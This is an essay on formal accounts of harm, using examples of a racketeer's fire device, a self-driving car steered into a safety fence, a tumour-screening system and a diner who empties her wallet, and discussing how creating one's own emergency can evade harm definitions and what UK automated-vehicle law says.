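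Even where the principle works, it gives little guidance about the act being scored. Carlson and colleagues imagine that X shoots Z dead and Y then fires into the corpse, having been ready to kill Z if X had not. Y's shot belongs to the harmful pair even though Z was already dead when it hit him, so an act can belong to a harmful pair without harming anyone. In the racket, the fee and the device belong to the pair equally, although the fee did all the damage and the device never went off. Scoring the fee on its own still gives a benefit of 0.3.

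### Harm that is not strict harm

Beckers and colleagues can assess the fee alone, and their verdict is the same as in the opening example. With d = 0.8 and R held at 0, its actual value, taking the fee harms the owner by 0.3, which is her whole loss. But H3 fails because without the fee the shop would in fact have burned and left her at 0.2, so the harm is not strict.

Setting the device does not count as a harm. If the modeller changes C to 0, the owner still ends at 0.5, because the racketeer takes the fee anyway. A judge also cannot treat the two steps as one compound cause. Changing both to 0 would leave the owner at 0.8 and satisfy H3, but AC3 rules out causes with superfluous parts, and taking the fee is already a cause without the device. A judge who penalises only strict harm therefore has nothing to penalise in either step or in their combination.

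Beckers and colleagues note a consequence of their definitions that makes this worse. If an act is a harm but not a strict harm compared with some alternative, choosing that alternative would have been a strict harm. Here the alternative is leaving the money in the till after setting the device. The shop would then have burned, so leaving the money would have been a strict harm of min(0.8, 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.3. Once the racketeer has set the device, a rule against strict harm permits him to take the money but not to leave it.

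A robber who takes the same fee by force, without a device, does a strict harm of 0.3, because the owner would otherwise have been at 0.8. The racketeer's victim loses just as much, but the device turns the strict harm into one the racketeer can excuse. He gives up little by setting it, because it never has to go off. The worse the fire he threatens, the more he can claim to have spared her. A judge who excuses non-strict harm therefore rewards him for setting the device. If the judge counts all harm, the robber and the racketeer both score 0.3, and the racketeer has no reason to set it.

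Counting all harm also counts against innocent people, though, as it did with the officer on the riverbank. A neighbour who discovers the device and takes the money from the till to pay the racketeer would also do a non-strict harm of 0.3, but unlike him, she deserves to be excused.

### Options the racketeer left out

The racketeer's excuse also depends on his having only two options when he reaches the till. Let A have a third value, 2, for disarming the device and taking nothing. A fire now breaks out only if C = 1 and A = 0, and A = 2 leaves the owner at 0.8. Taking the fee harms her by 0.3 compared with that option, with nothing held fixed. H3 holds because 0.5 is less than 0.8, so the harm is strict again. Beckers and colleagues add a third option for the same purpose in their self-driving car example.

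He may answer that the device has no off switch. But he could still have taken the money and returned it after midnight, which would have left the owner at about 0.8. To keep his excuse, he needs a machine that nobody can disarm and that also checks whether he has kept the money. A judge would probably regard such a machine as proof of his intent, but in the model it only removes options, which also removes the strict harm.

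Even with this machine, his conduct counts as a harm if we describe it with one variable instead of two. Let P be his whole plan, with one value for each of the four cells in the table. He chose "device and fee" and could have chosen "neither", which would have left the owner at 0.8. H3 holds, and the plan is a strict harm of 0.3. AC3 is no longer an obstacle, because a single variable has no parts to leave out. Only the modeller's way of dividing up the events has changed. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of causal models that they open such choices to debate. The racketeer will argue that he made two separate decisions and that only the later one is under review.

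### Comparing with doing nothing

A simpler comparison would avoid both the default utility and the list of options. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman proposes that an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had done nothing to her. The proposal is meant for cases like Bobby Knight's, where dismembering Phil is a poor standard of comparison for choking him. A good standard should be neutral, and doing nothing to someone neither helps nor hurts her.

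Suppose there is no device, and the racketeer will burn the shop himself unless he gets his fee. On the counterfactual comparative account, taking the fee benefits the owner by 0.3, for the same reason that spraying one eye benefited Batman. On Immerman's account it harms her by 0.3, because a racketeer who did nothing to her would neither take the fee nor light the fire.

The automatic device changes the verdict. Immerman specifies that doing nothing means doing nothing during the period in which the agent performed the act. For the fee, this is the few minutes the racketeer spent at the till. If he had done nothing in those minutes, the device he had already set would have burned the shop and left the owner at 0.2, so taking the fee benefits her by 0.3.

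Immerman accepts this kind of result. In a footnote, he imagines poisoning someone's drink, changing his mind, and knocking the glass out of her hand, causing a minor injury. He counts the blow as a benefit because it forestalls the actions of his former self. That seems right for a repentant poisoner. The racketeer has not repented, and he created the danger in order to profit from removing it, but his act, like the poisoner's, leaves the victim better off than doing nothing would.

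The device even passes Immerman's test for an external factor, which a good comparison should hold constant. A disease is external to its treatment because the treatment did not cause it and it would have persisted untreated. Likewise, taking the fee did not put the device in the shop, and it would have been there anyway. The test depends only on how the device is related to the act, not on whether the same man is responsible for both.

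Adding the option of disarming the device restored strict harm, but it does not help here. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman describes two rival gangsters who have orders to kill the same politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would have done it anyway. Immerman concludes that it does not matter whether the killer could have warned the police, because a warning would have benefited the politician, and withholding a benefit is not harming. By the same reasoning, the racketeer merely withheld a benefit from the shop owner by not disarming the device.

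Immerman also describes a driver freezing to death on a lonely road who agrees to pay a passer-by an enormous sum for a ride to safety. Immerman says the deal benefits the driver, although he finds it objectionable in other ways. If the passer-by had sabotaged the car that morning, the ride would still count as a benefit.

Immerman could give a better answer by using his treatment of several acts at once. In his example, two killers work as a team. One gives a witness a toxin that makes him unconscious and would later cause an agonising death, and the other stabs him while he sleeps. Each act benefits the witness, because without the toxin he would have been awake for the stabbing, and without the stabbing he would have woken in agony and then died. Immerman asks what would have happened if neither killer had done anything to him, and concludes that the set of acts was harmful. He is also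 willing to judge one person's successive acts as a whole, as when Batman gives Robin some golf clubs and then takes them back.

If the racketeer had done nothing to the owner from the start, she would have been at 0.8, so his conduct as a whole harmed her by 0.3. His readiness to use force no longer helps him, because the comparison is with a case in which he uses no force. Immerman leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful, and how to divide the harm among the acts. A rule that scores single acts would need answers to both.

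Comparing the act with the moral minimum would handle the fee better, but Immerman rejects this comparison. The moral minimum is what the agent would have done if he had met his obligations and gone no further. The racketeer was obliged to disarm the device and take nothing, so taking the fee was a harm of 0.3. Immerman objects that people are sometimes obliged to harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does what he ought to do, but he still harms the dog. That is a good reason not to define harm by obligation, but without obligation Immerman has no way to distinguish the racketeer from the repentant poisoner.

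### Kicks, songs and favours

Johansson and Risberg (2025) raise an objection in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that applies even without an automatic device. In their example, Alexandra kicks Brianna while singing her a song, and the song gives Brianna more pleasure than the kick gives her pain. Alexandra would have sung even if she hadn't kicked Brianna. But if she had done nothing to Brianna, Brianna would have been worse off, because she would not have heard the song. On Immerman's account, the kick therefore does not harm Brianna, and if benefit mirrors harm, it benefits her.

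A racketeer could exploit this. Suppose he takes a small fee that lowers the owner's utility by 0.1 and does her a favour worth 0.2 that he would have done even without the fee. She ends at 0.9 instead of the 0.8 she would have had if he had done nothing, so the fee counts as a benefit. The default-utility definition also fails to count the fee as a harm, just as it failed to count Alice's theft when Eve compensated Bob for his loss. The counterfactual comparative account correctly counts the fee as a harm, since the owner would have been at 1 without it.

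Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs to Immerman's account, including applying it only to the agent's total effect on the person. They find this repair disappointing because the debate is about which events harm people. It is less disappointing for judging a racket, since the device and the fee together cause a loss of 0.3. But a harmful act would still not count as harm if the agent did the person enough favours to outweigh it.

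Another repair compares what would have happened if the agent had done only the act in question with what would have happened if he had done nothing. The fee then counts as a harm of 0.3, because the fee without the device leaves the owner at 0.5. Setting the device counts as a harm of 0.6, because the device without the fee ends in a fire. The two harms add up to 0.9, three times what she lost. Johansson and Risberg reject this repair because, if someone injects a person with two chemicals that are very painful separately but very pleasant together, it counts each injection as a harm.

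Johansson and Risberg have also softened an earlier objection, which rests on a case where Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library and Bobby chokes him. If Bobby had not choked Phil, he would have given him correct directions. If Bobby had done nothing at all, Phil would have gone into the wrong building, where Bobby's brother Billy would have choked him. On Immerman's account, Bobby did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg still find this verdict unattractive but now think it defensible, because Phil was already on his way to Billy and Bobby had nothing to do with that. The racketeer cannot use this defence, because he had sent the fire that was on its way to the owner.

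### What a worse fallback is worth

The device in the racket improves the racketeer's score but brings in no extra money, since he would have taken the fee anyway. In bargaining, making the fallback worse can also win a better deal, and the mathematician John Nash worked out how much better in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

Two people can divide ten units between them if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, each gets a fallback. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. When a unit is worth the same to both, each receives her fallback plus half of what remains. With a fallback of (4, 4), two units remain, and the split is (5, 5).

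In the 1953 model, the parties choose the fallback themselves. Before bargaining, each picks a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. Suppose one side commits to an action that would leave it with 3 units and the other with 0. The two sides then divide the remaining 7 of the 10 units equally, so the split is (6.5, 3.5).

If the fallback is (t₁, t₂), the side that receives t₁ gets (10 + t₁ − t₂)/2 from the agreement. Only the difference between the fallbacks matters, so a threat benefits the side that makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Here the threatener lowers his own fallback by 1 and his victim's by 4, and gains half the difference, which is 1.5.

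The agreement leaves the victim 3.5 better off than she would be under the new fallback, while the honest bargain benefited her by only 1. But she now has less than the 4 she would originally have had without any agreement. Robert Nozick's distinction between threats and offers relies on this kind of earlier baseline.

We can apply the default-utility definition by keeping the amounts in units and setting d at 4. If we hold fixed that the threatener did not carry out his threat, the victim would have had 4 without the agreement, so the agreement harms her by 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. This harm is not strict if the only alternative is no agreement, because she would actually have ended with 0. But the threat binds the threatener only if the talks fail. He can still accept an even split, which would have given her 5, and the harm is strict in a model that includes this option. If the even split is also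 the default, so that d = 5, the strict harm is 1.5. To have the racketeer's excuse, a bargainer would have to commit himself to his terms as well as to his threat.

Nash required that something force the threatener to carry out the threat, because the threatener would not normally want to. In the example he would be giving up 4 units for 3, so without a commitment his victim has little reason to believe him. On Immerman's account, the commitment also determines whether the agreement harms or benefits her. If the threatener would have to act to carry out the threat, his doing nothing leaves her with 4, so the agreement harms her by 0.5. If a machine will carry it out, his doing nothing leaves her with 0, so the agreement benefits her by 3.5.

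Both sides can make threats. Suppose each commits to an action that would reduce its own payoff by 1 and the other side's by 4, and that the losses add up. The fallback is then (−1, −1), and the split goes back to (5, 5). Neither side has gained from its threat, but each now appears to benefit by 6 from an agreement that used to benefit it by 1.

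## The self-driving car with no safe fallback

The racketeer and the bargainer made the fallback worse on purpose. A manufacturer can also make the fallback worse through its decisions about what its product can do, and it may have no bad intentions. Beckers and colleagues open their paper with such a case.

In 2022, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland recommended that manufacturers, rather than drivers, should be legally responsible when self-driving cars crash. According to Beckers and colleagues, manufacturers turned this into a standard under which the driver needn't pay attention. If the car needs the driver to take control, it alerts him and gives him 10 seconds to do so. If he doesn't react, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops.

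In the example, a self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the car in 8 seconds, which is less time than the standard gives the driver, Bob. The software steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt, but much less badly than he would have been in the collision. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury.

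### Driving on or hitting the fence

Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. Let C = 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, and F = 1 if the software steers towards the fence. FH and CH record whether Bob's car hits the fence and whether it hits the other car. The equations are

F = C, FH = F, CH = C ∧ ¬FH.

The outcome O is 1 if FH and CH are both 0, 0.5 if FH = 1, and 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1. In the story, C = 1, so F = 1, FH = 1 and CH = 0, which gives O = 0.5.

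If we change F to 0 and let the other variables follow, CH becomes 1 and Bob's utility is 0. But CH was 0 in the story, so we may hold it at 0 when we change F, and his utility is then 1. With the default utility d set at 1, H1 and H2 hold, and steering into the fence harms Bob by min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. H3 fails because Bob's utility would have been 0 if the car had driven on. The harm is therefore not strict, and neither was the harm from the racketeer's fee once his device was running. The manufacturer can thus argue that its policy was justified.

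Carlson, Johansson and Risberg find no harm in a case that Beckers and colleagues consider essentially the same. They say the case involves no contrastive causation. Beckers and colleagues disagree, and complain that Carlson and colleagues never define causation, which makes it impossible to reconstruct how they reached their verdict.

### Alerting Bob

The manufacturer gave the software only two options for such emergencies. Representing Bob's complaint requires another value, F = 2, for alerting him and letting him drive. The outcome would then have depended on his driving skill.

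| What the software does | Bob's utility if he can avoid the crash | Bob's utility if he can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Drives on** | 0 | 0 |
| **Steers into the fence** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Alerts Bob** | 1 | 0 |

If Bob is right about his driving, changing F from 1 to 2 raises his utility to 1 with nothing held fixed. H3 now holds, and steering into the fence is a strict harm of 0.5. If he is wrong, he would have hit the stationary car, and the harm is again not strict. Beckers and colleagues claim only that the model lets both sides state their disagreement precisely, and they don't try to settle it.

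The two sides disagree about whether Bob could have avoided the crash and whether alerting him belongs on the list of options. The first is a question of fact, and simulator tests would provide some evidence. A 10-second allowance presumably has to cover slow drivers, so a quick one might well manage in 8 seconds. The second is a different matter. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the software had no routine for alerting him, but the manufacturer also decided which routines to write. If a judge copies the list from the software, the manufacturer, whose conduct is being judged, gets to decide whether the harm can be strict.

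The list also leaves out braking, which is odd, because the standard has the car slow down and stop when the driver doesn't respond. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 250 metres in 8 seconds, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop it within about 70 metres. Unless ice or a lorry close behind made braking dangerous, Bob could have ended up unhurt without touching the wheel, so the harm is strict regardless of his skill. The omission doesn't matter in an example meant to illustrate a definition, but in a real dispute Bob's lawyer should ask about it first.

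### The design decision as a variable

Beckers and colleagues examine what the software did on the road. The model below extends their analysis to cover whether the earlier design decision caused the injury.

Let M = 1 if the designers included a routine for alerting the driver at less than 10 seconds' notice, and M = 0 if they left it out. Let B = 1 if Bob would avoid the crash once alerted. A car with the routine alerts Bob and leaves the driving to him, and a car without it steers into the fence. The equations become

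F = C ∧ ¬M, FH = F, CH = C ∧ ¬FH ∧ ¬(M ∧ B),

with O as before. In the story C = 1, M = 0 and B = 1, so Bob again ends at 0.5.

The harm from steering into the fence is still not strict, because with M at 0, changing F to 0 sends Bob into the stationary car. But changing M to 1, with nothing held fixed, leaves him at 1, so leaving out the alert was a but-for cause of his injury and a strict harm of 0.5. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the collision would have been worse, since the software had to choose between the fence and the collision only because of the design. Nothing else would have sent the car into the fence, whereas the racketeer would have taken the fee even without setting the device.

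A judge can attribute this harm to the designers only if they could have included the alert, both technically and legally, d is above 0.5, and Bob could have avoided the crash. If B = 0, changing M to 1 puts Bob in the collision. The design then counts as a harm only if we hold CH at 0, so it isn't a strict harm.

The definition is too harsh on the designers if a regulator would have disabled the alert had they included it. Bob would then have hit the fence whatever the designers did. But the regulator didn't actually disable anything, so the modeller may hold that fact fixed, and on that assumption the alert would have saved Bob. H3 doesn't exclude ties, so leaving out the alert still counts as a strict harm, just as the officer on the riverbank strictly harmed a soldier he could not have saved.

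Designers can also affect B. Under the standard, Bob needn't pay attention, and a driver reading a newspaper takes longer to respond. If that is why he couldn't have avoided the crash, he could have avoided it only if he had been both alerted and paying attention. A judge would have to assess both decisions as a single plan, as with the racketeer. Otherwise a manufacturer gets a milder verdict by making its drivers less able to take over.

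The designers may have chosen well even if the car strictly harms a driver, because they were choosing for every driver at once. Suppose a fraction p of drivers could avoid the crash if alerted. A car that always steers into the fence strictly harms each of those drivers by 0.5, which averages 0.5p across all drivers. A car that always alerts the driver leaves the other drivers in the collision, where each is 0.5 worse off than at the fence, for an average strict harm of 0.5(1 − p). If p is 0.2, the averages are 0.1 and 0.4, so leaving out the alert was the better policy even though it strictly harmed Bob.

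This defence works only if the designers had to choose between the alert and the fence. But they could have programmed the car to alert the driver and then steer into the fence at the last moment if he had not taken over. Drivers able to avoid the crash would end at 1 and the others at 0.5. Unless a half-finished takeover caused a worse outcome, nobody would be worse off than with the fence alone, and the value of p would no longer matter.

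### The manufacturer's own policy as the default

All these verdicts depend on setting d to 1. The manufacturer could argue that the normal result of such an emergency is whatever its policy produces, which is a crash into the fence. Then d = 0.5, and since Bob's utility is not below 0.5, H1 fails and neither the steering nor the design counts as harming him. It no longer matters whether he could have avoided the crash or which options the designers left out. If they replaced the manoeuvre with a rougher one that left drivers with a utility of 0.3, d would fall to 0.3, and there would still be no harm under the definition.

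A default action has the same weakness, because an agent who performs it never does harm. Beckers and colleagues say their own definition avoids this problem, since the default utility need not be the utility of any default action. That is true, but their definition still allows someone to set the default utility to that of a default action.

They describe a hospital that uses an automated system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it sometimes overlooks a tumour that surgeons could have removed, and one such patient dies. Her family says that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital might be tempted to reply that using the system is "the optimal policy", and that one should compare her death only with outcomes possible under that policy.

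Both sides can be right about the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have operable tumours and that everyone whose tumour is found survives. The system misses five tumours, of which a human would have found three. Humans miss ten, of which the system would have found eight. Compared with human readers, the system saves eight patients and loses three, so using it is the better policy. With d at 1, it also strictly harms the three whom a human would have saved. The hospital's policy was optimal only among those it compared, because if both the system and a doctor had read every scan, only two patients would have died.

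Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, but the hospital's reply can also be read as an objection to the family's alternative. Either interpretation clears the hospital. If a human reading doesn't count as an alternative, and the system would have missed this tumour every time, then no better outcome was available and H2 fails. If instead the policy's result for this patient becomes her default, d is 0 and H1 fails.

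The policy's average result would be a more demanding default. In the invented numbers, that average is 0.95, counting survival as 1 and death as 0, so H1 holds for a patient who dies. But averaging wouldn't help Bob if the manufacturer averaged only over emergencies like his, because every driver in such an emergency ends up at 0.5. He would have to insist on an average over all journeys.

### The careful and competent driver

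A default set from outside shouldn't get worse when a manufacturer removes an option from its software. One candidate is the safety standard in Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be.

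This standard is a test for allowing vehicles onto the road, not a definition of harm to a passenger, so using it to set d is a further inference. One way to set d is to ask how Bob would have fared with a careful and competent driver. That driver would have seen the stationary car and braked, so d = 1 and H1 holds, however few options the software had. The standard doesn't settle H2 and H3, which still require a better alternative. To satisfy them, the model needs to include either the option of braking or the design variable.

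Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers handovers. Where the rules require a car to be able to ask its user to take over, the Secretary of State must try to ensure that the user has enough time to do so, that the car keeps travelling safely in the meantime, and that it copes safely if the user doesn't respond. A car that crashed 8 seconds into a 10-second handover would clearly fall short of this standard. Bob's car never asked him to take over, so he would have to rely on the general requirement that it travel safely.

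Little of this was in operation by late 2026. The official text of the Act, up to date to 12 June, still marked the part containing these sections as prospective. The Department for Transport published a draft statement of principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June and invited public comments by 9 September. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final version, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle as self-driving until it takes effect. The department's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the necessary secondary legislation.

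Other parts of the Act are moving faster. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) that from 7 January 2027 sellers may use terms such as "self-driving" only for authorised vehicles. This may encourage drivers to pay as much attention as their cars require. Another firm, Anthony Gold, notes in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since 3 September 2026, but with a safety driver ready to intervene.

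Manufacturers have some influence over the standard. The Act requires the Secretary of State to consult organisations that represent manufacturers, road users and road safety. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low. Industry respondents argued that a higher standard would be unrealistic, hard to measure and out of line with international rules. The Department for Transport gives similar reasons for its choice and adds that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits of the vehicles.

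The draft contains ten principles about driving behaviour and no numerical target. The department argues that too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to show whether they meet such a target. The trade association techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), welcomed the decision not to set one and asked the government to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Flexibility is reasonable for a standard that must cover every kind of road, but it leaves more room to argue after a crash about what a careful driver would have done.

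Much of the evidence also comes from the industry. The department cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but acknowledges that the findings may not apply to other companies or to Britain. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. The draft partly guards against flattering comparisons by requiring data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

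A manufacturer still can't lower the standard by redesigning its own car. Revising the statement would be easier than adopting it, since a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, but any revision must still aim at the level of careful and competent drivers. A manufacturer can choose where its car operates, because the test applies to the places and circumstances the car is designed for. Keeping a car off difficult roads is usually a sensible way to make it safer.

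A manufacturer can also benefit from starting the comparison later. If the careful driver takes the wheel 8 seconds before the collision, she brakes and Bob is unhurt. If she takes it one second before, the fence may be the best she can do, and d falls to 0.5. H1 then fails, so a car would face a lower standard because it detected hazards too late. The draft principles require vehicles to predict hazards as well as respond to them, which is a good reason to start the comparison while the car still has safe options.

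## The diner who left her money at home

Beckers and colleagues use the example of a diner, Alice, in *Quantifying Harm* to show that causing the least harm can differ from producing the most utility. Like a driver who takes the wheel too late, Alice has no good option left when she reaches the end of her meal with too little cash. Her bill is $100. A $20 tip gives the waiter a utility of 0.2, a $5 tip gives him 0.05, and so on. The customary tip is 20%, so they set the default utility d at 0.2. The restaurant accepts only cash tips, there is no cash machine nearby, and Alice has $5.

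If she leaves all $5, the waiter ends at 0.05, which is below d, so H1 holds. H2 fails because she couldn't have left more, so the harm is zero. If she leaves only $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could have left $5. The other $15 of the customary tip doesn't count in either case. If she had $30, leaving all of it would be best for the waiter, but any tip of $20 or more would cause no harm.

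This is fair to someone who is short of cash by accident. But suppose Alice had $30 and took $25 out of her wallet before she left home, so that she would have only $5 when the bill came. The value of d is still 0.2 by custom, but leaving $5 scores zero because she has lowered the best outcome she could still bring about. Beckers and colleagues don't discuss someone emptying her wallet on purpose, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

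### Two ways to be short of cash

Let W be the money in her wallet and T the tip she means to leave, both in dollars. The waiter receives min(T, W), the smaller of the two.

| | She means to leave $20 | She means to leave $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **She has $30** | $20 | $5 |
| **She has $5** | $5 | $5 |

In the first version, Alice knows that she would leave $20 if she had it, because she would be embarrassed not to, so she takes money out of her wallet beforehand. Then T = 20 and W = 5, and the waiter gets $5. If we change W to 30, he gets $20. Taking the money out is therefore a but-for cause of the small tip, and a strict harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Changing T can't get him more than $5, so what she does at the table does no harm. Under the counterfactual comparative account, too, the harm comes from taking the money out.

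In the second version, Alice is mean. She would have left $5 even from a full wallet, and she empties it down to $5 only to have an excuse, so T = 5 and W = 5. The waiter would still get $5 if we changed only the amount in her wallet or only the tip she meant to leave, so neither alone is a cause of his loss. Changing both would get him $20. Because both changes are needed, emptying the wallet and meaning to leave $5 together satisfy AC3 and count as a joint cause, which strictly harms him by 0.15.

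This verdict did not apply to the racketeer because taking the fee was a cause by itself, which made the device superfluous. Alice's steps form a pair only because either one alone would have kept the tip at $5. Feit's principle of plural harm selects the same pair. Petersson would object that if Alice had not done both, she would still have done one. A contrastive definition of causation provides an answer, because the modeller specifies the alternative, which here is doing neither.

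Whether the pair counts as a cause can depend on how one reads AC3. Suppose Alice has taken all but $5 out of her wallet and leaves only $1 of it. Changing T alone would get the waiter $5, and changing both T and W would get him $20. The main definition fixes the contrasting outcome. T alone cannot produce $20, so the pair is a cause of his getting $1 rather than $20, and the harm is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. In an appendix, Beckers and colleagues reword the definition for a proof, so that one part of a cause makes the rest superfluous if changing that part alone leads to *any* better outcome. Changing T alone leads to $5, so the pair no longer counts, and the only harm left is 0.04. On that wording, the harm would be 0.15 if Alice left all $5 but only 0.04 if she kept back $4 of it. They present the two versions as equivalent, so they probably didn't intend the difference, and the main definition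 is the one to use.

A badly chosen variable can also spoil the result. Let S be the shortfall, the amount by which the tip she means to leave exceeds what she has, so that the waiter receives T − S. When she has $5 and means to leave $5, S is 0. If we hold S at 0 and change T to 20, he gets $20. Her intention to leave $5 is then a cause by itself, and the pair no longer counts as one. A diner who was honestly short of cash and gave her last $5 would also count as harming the waiter by 0.15. The best reply is that S = 0 with T = 20 is impossible here, because nobody can hand over $20 from a wallet that holds $5. That is a good reason for a modeller to reject S, but it isn't part of the definition.

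### Asking about the wallet

The default-utility definition handles both versions correctly only if the preparatory step is a variable in the model and someone asks whether that step did harm. Causes consist of variables whose values the equations determine, so nothing in the context (the values set from outside the model) can be a cause. If the modeller starts the story when the bill arrives, the $5 is part of the context, as it is in the original example, and no calculation will reveal the missing $15.

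Even when the model includes the wallet, the result depends on which events the judge tests. A judge who tests only the tip finds zero harm in both versions. One who tests only the wallet finds the harm in the first version but misses it in the second. To find it there, the judge has to think of testing the two steps together. With ten earlier decisions, there are 1,023 possible combinations to test. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether even one given event did harm is intractable in the worst case, though they expect most practical cases to have few enough variables for an exhaustive search. They add, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, that a policymaker with many variables may prefer a simplified model. That is sensible, but a model that starts at the table would omit the wallet and therefore miss the harm.

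Suppose Alice's husband had taken the $25 without telling her, and she had meant to leave $5 anyway. His act and hers would then be a joint cause of the harm. Beckers and colleagues call each act part of a cause, but they give no rule for dividing the harm of 0.15 between husband and wife.

### Half the antidote

The same manoeuvre works on a person's health. A poisoner gives a man poison that will lower his well-being from 0.8 to 0.2, then gives him half a dose of the antidote, which leaves him at 0.5. The poisoner bought only half a dose, and nobody can get more in time.

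Set d at 0.8. Without the poison, the man would have stayed there, so the poisoning is a strict harm of 0.3. Supplying the antidote is not a harm, because without it he would have been at 0.2. (If the poisoner had the other half in his pocket, giving only half would be a strict harm of 0.3 as well. A judge should not add the two figures, since the man has lost 0.3 only once.)

The antidote is not a benefit either, because 0.5 does not exceed the default of 0.8. The poisoner still has a reason to supply it, because the half dose reduces the harm of his poisoning from 0.6 to 0.3. That reduction already gives him credit for the antidote, so it is not counted again as a benefit.

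The poisoner does get that credit if the judge resets d to 0.2, the man's condition after the poisoning. The antidote then confers a benefit of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the judge assesses the poisoning against 0.8 and the antidote against 0.2, the harm and the benefit cancel, although the man is 0.3 worse off than before he met the poisoner. With a full dose of the antidote, the judge would credit the poisoner with a benefit of 0.6 and no harm. If the judge uses 0.2 for both acts, H1 fails and the poisoning no longer counts as a harm.

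The modeller's choice of what to include again determines whether the definition permits the reset. In a footnote, Beckers and colleagues say that the default utility should in general depend on the context. If the poisoning is a variable in the model, it is not part of the context, so d cannot fall because of it. If the modeller starts at the bedside and takes the poisoning as given, the definition allows d to fall to 0.2. Leaving the preparatory step out of the model therefore hides the harm and also makes a benefit appear.

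But if d stays at 0.8, a doctor who happens to arrive with half a dose doesn't count as benefiting the man either, even though she has improved his condition by 0.3. Resetting d to 0.2 gives her the credit she deserves, but it gives the poisoner the same credit for the same act. To praise only the doctor, a judge has to know who administered the poison.

### The firebreak

Criminal courts face the same problem when a defendant has created the emergency that excuses him. Lawyers call it *actio libera in causa*, roughly an act that was free in its cause. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) contains the best-known proposal for dealing with it. In its central example, a man wants to burn his enemy's farm. He starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that someone will have to burn the farm as a firebreak, and then burns it himself. The law normally gives a defence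 to a person who does a lesser evil to prevent a greater one, and he is doing that when he burns the farm.

This defence resembles the excuse that H3 provides, except that the people it spares from something worse need not include the victim.

Robinson found American law on the subject inconsistent and often unfair. Colorado allowed the lesser-evils defence only if nothing the defendant did had caused the emergency. A camper whose faulty exhaust started a forest fire would therefore be guilty of arson if he burned a firebreak to contain it, even if he could not have known about the fault. Other states withheld the defence only from people who were at fault, but treated carelessness the same as a deliberate scheme. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, matches liability to fault more closely. Someone who carelessly creates an emergency loses the defence only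 for crimes that require only carelessness. But the provision doesn't mention people who create emergencies on purpose, which suggests that they keep the defence entirely.

Robinson's own rule lets the defendant keep his defence for the later act and punishes him for the earlier one, according to what he intended or risked when he did it. The man who starts the forest fire to burn the farm is guilty of starting the fire and of intentionally destroying the farm. If he merely realised that someone might have to burn the farm, he is guilty of recklessly destroying it.

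Robinson gives practical reasons for keeping the defence. Once the forest is on fire, the town needs a firebreak, whoever makes it. If the arsonist had no defence, the farmer could lawfully stop him from making one and let the town burn, and two people could set fire to the same field side by side, one lawfully and the other criminally. The arsonist also still has an incentive to save the town, because he may be liable for its destruction if he doesn't. The poisoner has the same incentive to supply the antidote when d stays at 0.8. Robinson adds that a person who creates a danger can have a duty to avert the harm, which would be another reason not to reward the poisoner for the half dose.

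One could object that the arsonist only attempted a crime against the farmer, because burning the farm was justified when he did it. Robinson replies that we must judge the net harm from the time before the defendant created the emergency. Judged from then, the arsonist caused both the forest fire and the loss of the farm. In the poisoning case, this means comparing the victim's 0.5 with his original 0.8, not with the 0.2 that the poison would have brought him to.

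The rule would also distinguish the racketeer from the neighbour who pays him out of the till, which strict harm could not do. Both could keep their defence, but only the racketeer would be held responsible for setting the device. It probably doesn't matter that he would have taken the fee anyway. Robinson's draft statute applies when the defendant causes the circumstances that justify the offence and then commits it, even if the offence would have happened otherwise. If small tips were a crime, the statute would by analogy apply to the Alice who would have left $5 even with a full wallet.

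Taking money out of one's own wallet is lawful, and Robinson considers whether lawful preparation can be enough for liability. Suppose D sends T a letter falsely claiming to have T's stolen watch. D knows that T is violent and will attack him to get it back, and he plans to kill T in self-defence. Sending the letter is not in itself a crime, but Robinson would hold D liable for murder, or at least attempted murder, because he sent it in order to kill T. He points out that other crimes already depend on intention in this way, as when possessing tools amounts to attempted burglary because the owner means to use them in a burglary.

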